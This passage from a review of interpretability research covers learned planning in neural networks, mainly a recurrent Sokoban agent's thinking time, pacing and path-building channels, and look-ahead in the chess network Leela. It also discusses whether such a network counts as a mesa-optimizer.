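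The DRC also handled more boxes than it had trained on. With seven boxes instead of four, performance fell by 3.5 percentage points for DRC(3,3) and 18.5 for DRC(1,1). I2A's performance had fallen by 34 points in an earlier test by its inventors. DRC(3,3) also lost less performance than DRC(1,1) when both were trained on fewer levels.

To separate the effect of stacking layers from that of repeating them, Guez and colleagues compared DRC(3,3) with two networks that also apply nine layers per move. DRC(9,1), which has nine different layers and doesn't repeat them within a move, learned more slowly at first but reached a similar final score. DRC(1,9), which runs a single layer nine times, did worse. When trained on harder levels, DRC(9,1) overtook DRC(3,3), scoring 94 per cent against 91.5. These results count somewhat against the idea that compact, reused weights make planning easier to learn,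 since DRC(1,9) reuses its weights the most. But DRC(9,1) is still recurrent, because it applies the same nine layers at every move and carries its memory from one move to the next.

### Waiting before the first move

For the thinking-time test, Guez and colleagues took trained networks and overrode their first actions with "do nothing" for up to ten steps, so the board stayed the same while the network kept processing it. The agent then played normally, with its weights unchanged. They ran five networks on the same 5,000 medium-difficulty levels. The DRC solved about 5 per cent more of them with the extra steps, while a flat LSTM did not improve.

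To make the medium set, Guez and colleagues trained a DRC(1,1) whose memory they erased after every move. It solved about 95 per cent of the ordinary levels, and they kept only newly generated levels that it failed ten times in a row. The medium set therefore consists of levels that a small network with no memory repeatedly failed, which is where extra time with a memory is most likely to help.

Bush and colleagues repeated the test with their own DRC(3,3) and found gains on both medium and hard levels. When they tested the other shapes, five extra steps let DRC(9,1) solve 5.3 per cent more of the medium levels, but DRC(1,9) only 0.8 per cent more. Both networks had applied 45 additional layers, so the benefit depends on what the network has learned to do with the extra time. DRC(1,9) was also the weaker player, solving 84.9 per cent of ordinary levels compared with 94.2 per cent for DRC(9,1).

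*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed study of this effect. It trained a new DRC(3,3) and found that six extra thinking steps raised the agent's success rate on medium levels by 4.7 per cent, with a slight decline beyond 16 steps. Levels that needed more waiting tended to have longer solutions. The extra steps mainly prevented hasty pushes. On levels that the agent solved only after waiting, it got its first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't wait. In one of these levels, the agent blocked the second box's path while pushing the first, but after waiting it moved the boxes in an order that left room for both.

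The benefit of extra thinking time appeared within the first 70 million training steps. On hard levels it grew until about 200 million steps and then held steady, while on medium levels it stayed flat or slowly shrank. Taufeeque and colleagues speculate that the network develops better heuristics for when to think on medium levels.

### Pacing

Taufeeque and colleagues also noticed that the agent sometimes walks in a circle and returns to its starting square without touching a box. This leaves the boxes where they were, and each step in their version of the game lowers the score by 0.1 points. They recorded 13,702 such cycles on medium levels, most of them starting within the first five steps. They explain the cycles as pacing, which gives the network more ticks before it has to push a box.

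Several experiments support the idea that the agent walks in cycles only to pass time. Forcing it to wait six steps at the start removed about 75 per cent of the early cycles. In another experiment, the agent was stopped just as it was about to begin a cycle and made to wait for as many steps as the cycle would have taken. In at least 60 per cent of levels, it then followed the same path as before for at least 30 steps, the median length of a solution on the training levels. Waiting therefore had largely the same effect as walking the cycle.

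To test whether training rewards the delay, Taufeeque and colleagues trained new agents that could choose to wait instead of moving. The penalty for moving was still 0.1 per step, while the penalty for waiting was between 0.05 and 0.1. As the penalty for waiting fell, the agents waited more often and walked in circles less, and the total number of steps they spent on the two stayed about the same. If the cycles were just clumsy navigation, waiting should not have replaced them. Some cycles remained, and these may be accidents. The researchers describe the agents' performance as similar throughout, but the share of levels solved ranged from 60 to 70 per cent, a wider spread than the whole effect of extra thinking time.

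Pacing for six steps loses the agent 0.6 points and, because training discounts rewards by 3 per cent per step, reduces the value of all later rewards by about 17 per cent. It is worthwhile only where it makes success much more likely, so training should favour it only on risky levels. The agent does seem to pace selectively. On hard levels, a probe of its future box moves was less accurate at the start of a cycle than at the same point in other attempts (an F1 score of 51 per cent against 68), and the probe's accuracy improved about 60 per cent faster during cycles than outside them.

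This need not involve search. Hanna and Corrado (2025), in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, studied agents that can take "thought actions", which change only the agent's internal state. They proved that a standard training update introduces a thought action only if the agent's existing behaviour would get more reward from the new internal state than from the old one. In their example, an agent in a corridor has two internal states, one in which it walks away from the goal and one in which it walks towards it. After one round of training, the agent switches state and then walks to the goal, without predicting outcomes or comparing routes. After four rounds it skips the switch when the goal is near, and after ten it never switches.

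Hanna and Corrado also proved that an optimal agent never takes thought actions, because it could earn the same rewards sooner by acting at once. That would explain why the benefit of waiting fades on medium levels. But the proof assumes that the agent can learn the right action for every situation without thinking. A DRC can apply only nine layers per move, which may not be enough on a hard level, so pacing could remain useful however long the agent trains.

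### Larger boards

A network that has learned a general procedure should also work on boards larger than any in training. The DRC's final layers accept only a ten-by-ten board, so Taufeeque and colleagues replaced them with probes trained to read the next action at every square, then combined the readings into one choice. The combined choice matched that of the original layers about 78 per cent of the time on medium levels.

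They then tested the agent on a public collection of Sokoban levels. It solved 221 of 486 levels that fitted within ten by ten, 38 of 203 that were larger in one dimension, and 64 of 484 that were larger in both. Some of the levels it solved had three to four times as much area and as many boxes as its training levels. Memorization does not easily explain how the agent solved any of these without retraining. Still, it failed on more than half of the levels of familiar size, so size was not its only difficulty, and the makeshift output probably caused some of its failures.

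To test the effect of solution length alone, Taufeeque and colleagues built levels in which the agent has to push boxes along a zigzag of lanes, which is simple but takes many moves. The agent solved these on boards up to 15 by 15 and failed on every larger one, however long it waited. A pathfinding program would have solved the larger boards too, but taken longer. In a later study of the same network, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) multiplied some of the network's internal weights by 1.4, and the agent solved a 40-by-40 level. They attribute this to the stronger weights keeping long paths stable in the network's memory.

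### How a network could gain from time without searching

Extra steps help with any calculation that takes many steps, including ones that involve no search. Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021), in *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, trained recurrent networks to take a string of 32 zeros and ones and output, at each position, whether the number of ones so far was odd or even. On 40-digit strings, the networks got 25 to 35 per cent right with 9 to 11 iterations, but more than 90 per cent with additional iterations. They settled the answers in order from the start of the string to the end. The same kind of network also gained from extra iterations on mazes and chess puzzles.

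One such network appears to solve mazes by dead-end filling. This method fills in any square with only one open neighbour, unless it is the start or the goal, and repeats until nothing changes. In a maze without loops, only the correct route remains. Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024), in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, tested the network, which had been trained on nine-by-nine mazes. With 3,000 iterations, it solved all their test mazes up to 99 by 99, provided that the mazes had no loops and the start was a dead end, as in training. In a test on about 143,000 mazes, its output matched that of dead-end filling 98.8 per cent of the time.

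Dead-end filling is a local rule, and it never forms or compares routes. In the five-by-five maze with the blocked corridor, it would close the corridor at once but leave both ways round, with nothing to choose between them. The network failed in the same way on mazes with loops, and running it beyond 30 iterations didn't help. (The match isn't perfect. The network also failed on some mazes that dead-end filling solves, where the start had several open neighbours.)

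A similar process could help in Sokoban. A network might start at the corners and gradually mark the squares from which a box can never reach a target, then push boxes greedily while avoiding those squares. Because marking would take several steps, waiting would help most at the start of a level and would prevent hasty pushes, as Taufeeque and colleagues observed.

Average scores can also hide how an improvement happens. Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, studied a recurrent network that solves very hard Sudoku puzzles. Its average error over many puzzles fell smoothly with every step, as if the network were gradually refining its answers. But on a single puzzle, the error usually stayed flat for many steps and then dropped suddenly to zero, or never dropped at all. Ren and Liu conclude that the network is in effect guessing, settling on one candidate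 answer after another, and that more steps give it more guesses. The 5 per cent gain in Sokoban is also an average, so it could come from refinement, repeated guesses or a slowly spreading rule.

Some of the DRC's behaviour fits poorly with search. Taufeeque and colleagues found little relation between the number of waiting steps the agent needed to solve a level and the number of positions that A*, a classical search algorithm, had to examine to solve it. On one larger level, the agent succeeded with up to 16 waiting steps but failed with 32 or more. A search that keeps its best solution so far can't lose it by running longer. They also looked inside the network for estimated values of competing plans and found none. They conclude, with low confidence, that the DRC does not generate several plans and pick the best, though it may search in some way that their tests missed.

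### High scores without recurrence

The ResNet keeps no memory between moves, so it cannot store a half-finished plan or benefit from waiting, yet it solves 96 per cent of the ordinary levels. *Symbolic Relational Deep Reinforcement Learning based on Graph Neural Networks* (2020) reports the same score for a quite different network without recurrence. Even the small DRC(1,1) reached about 95 per cent with its memory erased after every move. A network can therefore score highly on these levels without building up a plan over several moves.

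The ResNet's size does not explain its score either. Guez and colleagues listed the ResNet at 53 million weights and the DRC at 2 million, but some of their figures were typographical errors. In the replication by Taufeeque and colleagues, the ResNet had 3.07 million weights and the DRC had 1.29 million.

The DRC's advantage is larger on harder levels. After a billion training steps, Taufeeque and colleagues' DRC solved 99.2 per cent of ordinary levels, compared with 95.4 per cent for their ResNet. On medium levels, the DRC solved 70.4 per cent and the ResNet 50.0 per cent. This is better evidence that recurrence contributes something. But the medium set contains only levels that a network without memory had failed to solve, which puts other networks without memory, such as the ResNet, at a disadvantage.

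Results from MuZero, an agent with built-in tree search, raise a further doubt about Sokoban as a test of planning. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) found that MuZero solved 97 per cent of Sokoban levels. Search was most useful during training, where it produced better examples to learn from. After training, search helped much in only two of the eight tasks tested, Go on a nine-by-nine board and swinging up a two-jointed pendulum. The trained network could choose most Sokoban moves well without search.

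None of this shows that the networks without recurrence rely on heuristics. A deep ResNet applies many layers in a row, so it could work out a plan within a single move. Bush and colleagues found signs of this in their own ResNet, where probes for future box moves became more accurate up to about the tenth layer.

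## Inside a Sokoban-playing network

Test scores and thinking time don't show what the DRC computes before it moves, so Bush and colleagues looked for plans in its activations. They trained a DRC(3,3) for 250 million steps on the usual Sokoban levels with the border walls removed, leaving an 8×8 board. The agent solved 97.3 per cent of levels it had not seen in training.

### Reading the plan square by square

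Since the DRC's memory has the same layout as the board, Bush and colleagues guessed that it would store its plans square by square. For every square, they trained probes to predict the direction in which the agent will be moving when it next steps onto the square, and the direction in which a box will next leave it. Each prediction is either up, down, left, right or never. If the agent is going to push a box three squares to the right and then one up, the correct box predictions for the squares it leaves are right, right, right and up. These labels depend on what the agent goes on to do, so the researchers labelled the squares after it had finished each level.

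The probe for a square received only the 32 numbers that one layer of the DRC stores there. For box moves, its F1 score, averaged over the five answers, was 0.93 in the second layer. A baseline probe given the same square of the raw board scored 0.25, but this baseline is easy to beat because one raw square contains very little information. When both probes also received the eight surrounding squares, the baseline's score rose to 0.52 and the DRC probe's only to 0.95. The network therefore stores most of what it computes about a square's future at that square. The agent's own movements were somewhat harder to decode, with a score of 0.85 in the third layer.

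Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) trained similar probes on their own DRC, using hard levels and leaving out the first five steps of each, when the plan is still forming. Their probe for box moves predicted at least 90 per cent of the moves 50 steps before they happened, a span longer than most solutions to training levels.

### Plans that change before the agent moves

Bush and colleagues also decoded the plan after each tick to see how it develops. In one level, the decoded plan at first sent a box down a short corridor to a nearby target. That push would have blocked the corridor and kept the agent from reaching the side of the box it had to push from next. Over the following ticks, a longer route replaced the short one. In another level, the plan sent two boxes to the same target for the first three ticks. One of the boxes could not reach any other target, and by the fifth tick the plan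 sent the other box elsewhere.

The routes grew forward from boxes and backward from targets, often several at once, and joined in the middle. Bush and colleagues compare this to bidirectional search, a standard way to reduce the work of finding a route when both ends are known. The network even formed routes between boxes and targets on boards from which the researchers had removed the agent, although it sometimes lost them after many steps. The network found a way round when a wall appeared across a planned route during play, but when a wall disappeared and opened a shortcut, it changed its plan in only three of the five levels shown. Bush and colleagues conjecture that the network treats some routes as finished and stops looking for better ones.

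Bush and colleagues designed these levels by hand to make the plans easy to see, so the examples don't show how often such revisions happen in ordinary play. To measure the average effect, they made the agent wait five steps at the start of 1,000 levels, which gave it 15 extra ticks. In every layer, the decoded plans matched the agent's later behaviour better as the ticks went by. Bush and colleagues take this match as a measure of the plan's quality, but strictly it measures how closely the agent follows the plan. An agent that immediately settled on a bad plan and stuck to it would also score well.

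Another test examined whether longer corridors required more thinking time. Each level had a corridor with a box and a target at its far end. A second target was at the entrance, with a second box right beside it. Pushing the second box onto the near target earns a point immediately but blocks the corridor permanently. To solve at least half of the levels, the agent needed no waiting steps when the corridor was two squares long, two when it was ten squares long, and three when it was fourteen. In the decoded plans for the longest corridors, the agent's route extended backward from the far end, one square at a time. When the route reached the entrance, the plan for the second box changed, and the agent pushed that box out of the way instead.

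A slowly spreading rule would also need more time in longer corridors, as dead-end filling does in mazes. But here the probes show that what spreads is a route, which the agent then follows.

### Steering the agent onto a longer route

Bush and colleagues tested whether the agent uses these plans by building levels with a short route and a long one. In some levels, the agent had to walk to the boxes, and in others it had to push a box to a target. They made 200 levels of each kind by rotating and reflecting 25 originals. Without intervention, the agent took the short route.

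At every step, the researchers added the probe's vector for "never" to the network's memory of each square on the short route. They also added a direction vector at the start of the long route until the agent had set off along it. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the experiment with random vectors of similar size.

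| Layer changed | Agent's route: probe vectors | Agent's route: random vectors | Box's route: probe vectors | Box's route: random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors worked surprisingly often on the agent's route, but their results varied widely, with a standard deviation of more than 30 percentage points. Presumably, almost any strong disturbance along the short route can sometimes push the agent off it. The result is clearest for box routes in the third layer, where random vectors almost never worked. Plans decoded after the intervention also contained the long route, which suggests that the agent was following a new plan rather than stumbling onto another path.

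Another experiment used 200 levels similar to the corridor levels, none of which the agent could solve without waiting. This time the researchers added a single vector to the target square at the corridor's entrance, representing the agent walking in through that square. Adding it in the second layer was highly successful at getting the agent to push the box aside and solve the level. The vector contains no information about the box, so the network must have computed that a box on that square would conflict with the planned walk. A vector about the box itself worked no better than random vectors in the second layer but worked well in the third. Bush and colleagues infer that the network detects such conflicts in the second layer or between the second and third.

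This is the study's best causal evidence that the network evaluates its plans, but it is fairly modest, because a rule against leaving boxes on the agent's planned path would produce the same effect.

Taufeeque and colleagues worried that handcrafted levels were too easy a test, so they intervened at 24,000 points in hard levels from the standard collection. Interventions with their box probe changed the direction of a push as intended in 49.3 per cent of cases. Many of the failures were pushes that would have trapped the box. The figure rose to 82.5 per cent when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without an obvious trap. For the agent's movements, the figures were only 7.1 and 20.7 per cent. The network therefore seems to derive the agent's movements from its plan for the boxes. When the researchers stopped intervening, the network usually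 formed a better plan and followed it.

### When the plans appear in training

Bush and colleagues saved a copy of their agent every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. They trained new probes on every copy and counted how many of 1,000 medium levels each copy could solve only if it waited five steps first. The copies that benefited from waiting were also the ones whose plans were easy to read. The benefit was larger in copies whose plans improved more over the 15 extra ticks.

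Some correlation was likely anyway, because an agent gets better at many things early in training, and probes can predict its behaviour more easily as it becomes more regular. The steering experiments are better evidence that the agent uses the plans. The saved copies show that most of the plan representation formed within the first fifth of training and improved slightly afterwards, so the agent didn't spend most of its training perfecting simple rules and turn to planning only at the end.

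### How the network builds a path

Probes can detect a plan in a network but don't show how the network forms it. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting learned search*, traced much of that process in the weights of the network from the 2024 study. The paper's final version appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026 as *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*.

The network's three layers store 96 numbers for each square. The values of one of these numbers across the whole board are called a channel. Taufeeque and colleagues examined all 96 channels by hand and found that 59 of them, which they call path channels, store future moves. For example, a high value at a square in a "box-down" channel means that a box on that square will move down. Twenty of the path channels are for boxes, ten are for the agent, and the other 29 combine several directions.

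Short-term path channels cover roughly the next ten steps, and long-term ones cover ten to fifty steps ahead. When two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel holds the later move until the earlier one is over, and then the move passes into a short-term channel.

The network builds and edits these maps with kernels. A kernel is a small grid of weights, three by three in the recurrent layers, that updates a square using the numbers at that square and its neighbours. A 20-by-20 level with one box illustrates the whole process.

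The encoder kernels, which process the picture of the board, start paths from both the box and the target. They activate squares ahead of the box and squares from which a push would bring a box onto the target. Other kernels then extend each path by one square in a straight line, forward from the box and backward from the target. Another group makes a path turn by activating a channel for a different direction. These turning kernels have smaller weights, so a path normally runs straight until something stops it.

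In this level, the path grew upwards from the target, so a box following it would travel down. At a junction, the path could continue up or turn left. The straight continuation was stronger, so the path went on up to a wall, turned there, and reached a dead end at another wall.

At that wall, the network gave the path channel a strong negative value. The kernels that extend paths also spread negative values, so the dead-end stretch weakened square by square, back towards the junction. Channels for different directions suppress each other at any one square, and the upward path had been suppressing the left turn. Once the upward path weakened, the left turn grew and met the path coming from the box, completing a usable route.

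The agent's channels then copy the box's route, shifted by one square because the agent has to stand behind the box, and add a path from the agent to the box. Another set of channels picks out the move at the agent's current square and passes it to the output layers. After each move, the new picture of the board cancels the part of the plan the agent just carried out.

### Tests of the mechanism

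Taufeeque and colleagues tested the pruning by making the negative values at the dead end positive. The decoded route then went through the wall. They repeated this in positions from 512 levels where a stretch of path had collapsed next to a negative value. The change prevented the collapse in 85.1 per cent of cases for long-term channels but only 48.9 per cent for short-term ones, where negative values also have other uses. They tested the competition between directions on a level with two equally good routes for a box, one going down first and the other right first. Normally one route soon suppressed the other. After they deleted the kernels connecting the two directions, both routes stayed active.

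They also tested whether the network needs path channels to carry its plan from one step to the next. For a group of channels, they replaced the stored values with the values the network computed from the previous picture alone, starting with an empty memory. This erases anything the channels had accumulated earlier but leaves them working within the current step.

| Channels whose memory was wiped | Fall in solve rate on medium levels |
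|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| 37 path channels chosen at random | 41.3% |
| The 37 other channels | 10.5% |

Wiping path channels did about four times as much damage as wiping the same number of other channels. The plan seems to be mostly in the path channels, but wiping the others still caused a 10.5 per cent loss, which is too large to dismiss them as merely auxiliary.

The mechanism also explains why the network fails on large boards. Path values fade as a path gets longer, and in the original network they rarely extend beyond 10 to 15 squares, which was enough on the training boards. Strengthening the kernels that maintain the network's memory therefore let it solve a 40-by-40 version of the dead-end level above. The same change raised its limit on zigzag levels to 25 by 25. The paper gives the factor needed for the 40-by-40 level as 1.4 in the main text but 1.2 in the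 appendix. The appendix also shows a failure at 1.4, where the plan got stuck in a loop and the activations elsewhere changed erratically. Even so, a repair based on the proposed mechanism worked on boards with sixteen times the area of those in training, which suggests that the account is at least roughly right.

Taufeeque and colleagues trained four more networks from different random starting points to check that the first was not a fluke. An automatic method found between 28 and 36 channels for future moves in each, compared with 38 in the original. All four networks had long-term and short-term channels and similar kernels for extending paths, and most had the mutual suppression between directions. Training therefore repeatedly produces much the same solution, at least with this architecture and these levels.

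The suppression develops early. Taufeeque and colleagues tracked the average weight *s* connecting each direction's channels to themselves and the average weight *c* connecting them to other directions, and computed

(s − c) / (|s| + |c|).

This measure went from −1 to +1 at around 19 million training steps, less than 1 per cent of the way through a two-billion-step run. They describe the change as a rapid phase transition. But the measure equals +1 whenever *s* is positive and *c* is negative, however small they are, so two weights drifting slowly through zero would also make it jump. Both weights were close to zero before the jump and kept growing long afterwards. This is compatible with gradient descent building the mechanism gradually, which matters for the worry that a search mechanism might be useless until most of it is in place.

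### Search or local rules

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues doubted that this network compares plans, partly because they did not find a value for each plan inside it. A year later, Taufeeque and colleagues described the network as performing bidirectional search. In the newer account, the network compares path activations on individual squares, so a probe for one value per plan could easily miss the comparison.

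Search differs from a rule like dead-end filling in that it forms candidate routes and chooses between them by whether they succeed or fail. The DRC does this for the route of a single box. It extends alternatives, abandons the ones that hit walls and keeps one that connects, and the same kernels do this on boards of every layout. The objection to calling this search is that every step follows a local rule and no part of the network ranks complete solutions. But many textbook algorithms are also local when they run on a grid. For example, breadth-first search, which the searching maze program uses, repeatedly marks each free square next to a marked one.

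The difficulty of Sokoban lies largely in how the boxes affect each other. A classical solver searches over positions of the whole board, so it can detect that filling the front target first will block the back one. Taufeeque and colleagues found no such unified representation in the DRC, which handles each box separately. The network sometimes leaves one box to work on another to save steps, and they can't yet explain what triggers the switch. Bush and colleagues' examples of two boxes competing for one target indicate that the plans for different boxes interact, but nobody has traced that interaction in the weights. The evidence so far fits a network that searches for routes and coordinates them with heuristics, at least some of which remain unidentified.

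### A value function and a mesa-optimizer

*Interpreting learned search* claims in its full title to have found "a transition model and value function". A transition model predicts what each action does to the environment, and a value function estimates how good a situation or plan is. The final version's title mentions only path channels and the kernels that extend them. In the slides for their conference talk, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues still claim a transition model but only "sort of a value function".

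In the first version of their paper, Taufeeque and colleagues argued that path activations act as values because stronger paths survive and weaker ones disappear. They seem right to have retreated from that claim, because the training reward includes a penalty for every step and the path activations don't measure length. The researchers started the network with two half-built routes for the same box, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer route because its final stretch was straight and arrived with a higher activation. When the longer route had three squares left to go and the shorter one had two, the network chose the shorter one. It usually finds short routes only because they tend to connect first. Breadth-first search finds short routes for the same reason, so the result is consistent with search, but it is evidence against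 the idea that the network estimates how much reward a plan will bring.

The extension kernels encode where a box ends up after a push, so "transition model" describes them better. But they predict the movement of one box at a time and never produce a complete future board position.

Through all of this, the researchers kept their claim to have found a mesa-optimizer. The first version says that the network settles whether such systems exist, and the slides call it a concrete example. The definition of Hubinger and colleagues requires both search and an explicitly represented objective. The search for box routes arguably meets the first requirement, but the objective is harder to locate. The kernels start paths at targets and stop them there, so the aim of getting boxes onto targets is built into the procedure. The researchers have not found a separate representation of the goal that scores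 whole solutions. Whether this built-in aim counts as explicitly represented depends on how strictly one reads the definition.

The account of the network is also incomplete, and Taufeeque and colleagues say they only "partially reverse-engineer" it. They could not label 21 of the 96 channels, and some of those 21 seem to matter on difficult levels. Moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, sometimes changes which plan the network chooses, in ways that don't correspond to the best solution. An exact account of what the network optimizes would have to explain those choices too.

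### Other networks and another game

The DRC's board-shaped memory and repeated layers make it unusually well suited to this kind of planning, so Bush and colleagues repeated their tests on a ResNet with 24 blocks of layers.

The ResNet also stored future moves square by square. Probes for the agent's moves kept improving until about the sixteenth layer, about six layers later than probes for box moves, so the network may plan where the boxes should go before it plans how to reach them. In two of the four levels for which the researchers displayed plans, the network had a working plan by the tenth layer. Steering worked very well in the first layer, even though probes were more accurate in later layers. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network forms a plan at the start and then refines it, but they call this evidence preliminary.

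If the ResNet finding holds up, a network can learn to plan without reusing weights. The ResNet has separate weights in every layer, so training had to produce the steps of path-building many times over, and apparently did. Reusing weights may still make planning easier to learn, as has been argued for recurrent networks.

The evidence from a second game, Mini PacMan, is more limited. The agent moves through a maze, eats food and avoids ghosts, which it can chase for a while after eating a pill. Bush and colleagues trained a DRC(3,3) on random mazes of 13 by 13 squares. They found little with the probe for the agent's movements that had worked in Sokoban. After some experimenting, they had more success with a probe for the squares the agent would visit within the next 16 steps. The decoded squares tended to form connected paths, often leading to a pill or to a ghost the agent could eat, and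 the paths changed considerably during play.

The researchers suspect that the agent plans as far as its next destination, whatever the distance. If so, a fixed limit of 16 steps only roughly matches what the network represents. They could not tell whether the network stores the direction of each step or only the squares the agent will visit. Because they did not try to steer the network, the Mini PacMan result shows only that future positions can be read from it, which could also be true of a network without a plan.

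Both games are played on a grid where each action affects only nearby squares, and Sokoban also has obvious places to start a path from either end. Taufeeque and colleagues caution that transformers and other designs may learn quite different algorithms, even for Sokoban. Bush and colleagues leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

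## Inside a chess-playing network

Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a hand-written tree search. Its recent networks are transformers, so unlike the DRC, they can't repeat the same layers within a move. To test whether such a network looks ahead by itself, researchers switch off the tree search and let the network choose each move in a single run. One version playing this way reached a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, which is far better than most amateurs but clearly below the best human players.

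### Learning from a search

The network treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so every square has its own list of activations. A fixed code on each token marks the squares that some piece could reach from there in one move, which builds part of the geometry of chess into the network. The version that Jenner and colleagues studied has 109 million weights in 15 layers, numbered here from 0 to 14. Each layer contains 24 attention heads, which can carry different information between squares. To score a move, the network combines the final activations at the square the piece leaves with those at the square where it lands. It then turns the scores into its policy output, a probability for every legal move. A separate value output estimates the chances of winning, drawing and losing.

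Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, describe how the network learns. Leela plays games against itself, and before each move it runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations. The policy output suggests which moves to explore, the value output judges the positions the search reaches, and moves with better results receive more visits. Leela then plays the move with the most visits. Training teaches the policy output to match the whole distribution of visits. If N(m) is the number of visits to move *m*, the target for that move is π(m) = N(m)/ΣN, and training reduces

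−Σ π(m) log p(m),

where p(m) is the network's own probability for the move. If a sacrifice receives 720 of 800 visits, for example, its target is 0.9.

The Sokoban agents had much less to learn from than Leela. An agent that learns only from reward has to play a sacrifice, and then continue well enough to profit, to learn that it works. Leela's search can try the sacrifice in its tree, follow it to checkmate and shift its visits toward it, so the network is trained on the right move even if its own first choice was different. The network learns to give in one run the answer that the search found by looking ahead. Leela therefore doesn't test Hubinger and colleagues' guess that a model-free agent would have to learn something like tree search to play chess well.

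But the target covers only the first move and leaves out the later moves that the search predicted, so it doesn't show the network how to reach the answer. If the network represents those later moves when it chooses the first, it probably does so because they help it predict the search's result.

### One position, layer by layer

Jenner and colleagues looked for positions where simple rules were unlikely to be enough. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning move and a known best continuation for both sides. They count each player's turn as a separate move, so the third move is the solver's second. To filter the puzzles, they used Leela and a much smaller chess network with 390,000 weights. They kept a puzzle only if Leela gave each of the solver's moves a probability of at least 50 per cent and the small network gave none of them more than 10 per cent. The small network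 also had to give the opponent's reply at least 50 per cent, which made the line predictable. About 22,500 puzzles remained, or 2.5 per cent of the original set.

In one of these puzzles, Black's king is in the corner on h8, behind a pawn on h7. White moves a knight to g6, giving check. Black's only reply is to take the knight with the pawn, which opens the column in front of the king. White's rook then moves from d4 to h4 and gives checkmate. The knight move gives away a piece, so it is a good move only because of the rook move two turns later.

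For activation patching, Jenner and colleagues made a second version of each position with a small change that ruined the solution. They chose changes that strongly affected Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the small network's. In this puzzle the change was on h6, which lies between the rook's destination and the king. They then ran Leela on the original position, replacing the activations of one square in one layer with those from the changed position. In an early layer, the replacement did the most damage at h6. In the middle layers it did the most damage at h4, where the rook will land, and in late layers at g6, where the knight lands. One would expect this order if the network used the state of h6 to judge the rook move and then used that judgement to score the knight move.

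The same pattern appeared across the whole set. Jenner and colleagues measured damage as the fall in the log odds of the correct move, ln(p/(1 − p)). In layer 10, replacing the activations at the third move's landing square lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13. For comparison, they took the most damaging other square in each puzzle, excluding the first move's landing square and any square they had changed. The average fall there was only 0.55, enough to reduce 50 per cent to 37.

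One attention head, L12H12 (head 12 of layer 12), seems to carry much of this information from the third move's landing square to the first's. A head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 attention weights for each position, one for every pair of squares. In L12H12, the weight connecting the third move's square to the first's was the largest in 29.8 per cent of puzzles. Setting this weight to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10 per cent of puzzles, a much larger effect than setting the other 4,095 to zero together.

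Other heads follow the movements of particular pieces. Jenner and colleagues identified 22 knight heads, 27 bishop heads and 29 rook heads, whose attention patterns resemble the legal moves of those pieces. If the network considers what a rook on h4 would do, the rook heads are a natural place for that computation. To test this, the researchers stopped these heads from carrying information out of the third move's landing square, except back to the square the piece came from. The network could still use the third move itself, but not its consequences. This lowered the log odds of the correct move by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of the puzzles whose solutions continued beyond the third move. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, had little effect.

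A probe given the first move's landing square predicted the third move's landing square from the network's activations after layer 12 with 92 per cent accuracy. The same kind of probe reached only 15 per cent on an untrained copy of the network.

These results are good evidence that later moves affect Leela's choice, but only in an unusual set of positions. In 83 per cent of the filtered puzzles, up from 47 per cent before filtering, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because it captures a sacrificed piece. The effects were generally weaker in the other puzzles, where the single weight in L12H12 mattered less than the remaining 4,095. Jenner, one of the researchers, added in the discussion of a post about the work that the mechanisms seemed much less common in random positions, and that much of Leela's strength comes from very good decisions in ordinary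 ones.

### Longer lines

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) extended these tests to the fifth and seventh moves (the solver's third and fourth). The fifth move's landing square mattered in most groups of puzzles, while the effect of the seventh was small. A probe could predict the seventh move's square only slightly better from the trained network than from an untrained one, so the seventh move is probably close to the limit of what the network represents.

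The results depended heavily on which moves landed on the same square. L12H12 was the most important head when the opponent captured on the first move's square and the third move landed elsewhere. It mattered much less when all three moves landed on different squares. It was also more active in puzzles that ended in checkmate, while another head, L12H17, was more active in the other puzzles. This specialization makes the network look more like a collection of chess-specific mechanisms, because a general procedure for looking ahead shouldn't need different parts for delivering checkmate and winning a piece.

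Some of those mechanisms seem to work at several depths. When moves three, four and five in one puzzle had the same arrangement of landing squares as moves one, two and three in another, the head L12H12 often treated them similarly, carrying information back from the fifth move's square instead of the third's. Cruz takes this as a sign that the head responds to a pattern wherever it occurs in a line, although a few groups of puzzles didn't fit.

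Probes can read the opponent's moves from the network's activations, but neither study found that changing the activations on the squares where those moves land had a strong direct effect. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies in their puzzles may be too obvious to matter, or that hiding the opponent's best reply doesn't make the first move look any worse.

### One line or several

Following one forced line is much easier than searching. In the knight sacrifice, Black has a single reply, so there is only one continuation to follow. If each side had three reasonable moves at every turn, there would be 27 continuations after three moves, and a first move that looks good in one of them might fail in another. Jenner gives the example of a network that follows one promising line and falls back on a safe move if that line turns out badly. Such a network looks ahead but arguably doesn't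 search. Jenner strongly suspects that Leela sometimes compares several lines, but the paper's experiments didn't test this.

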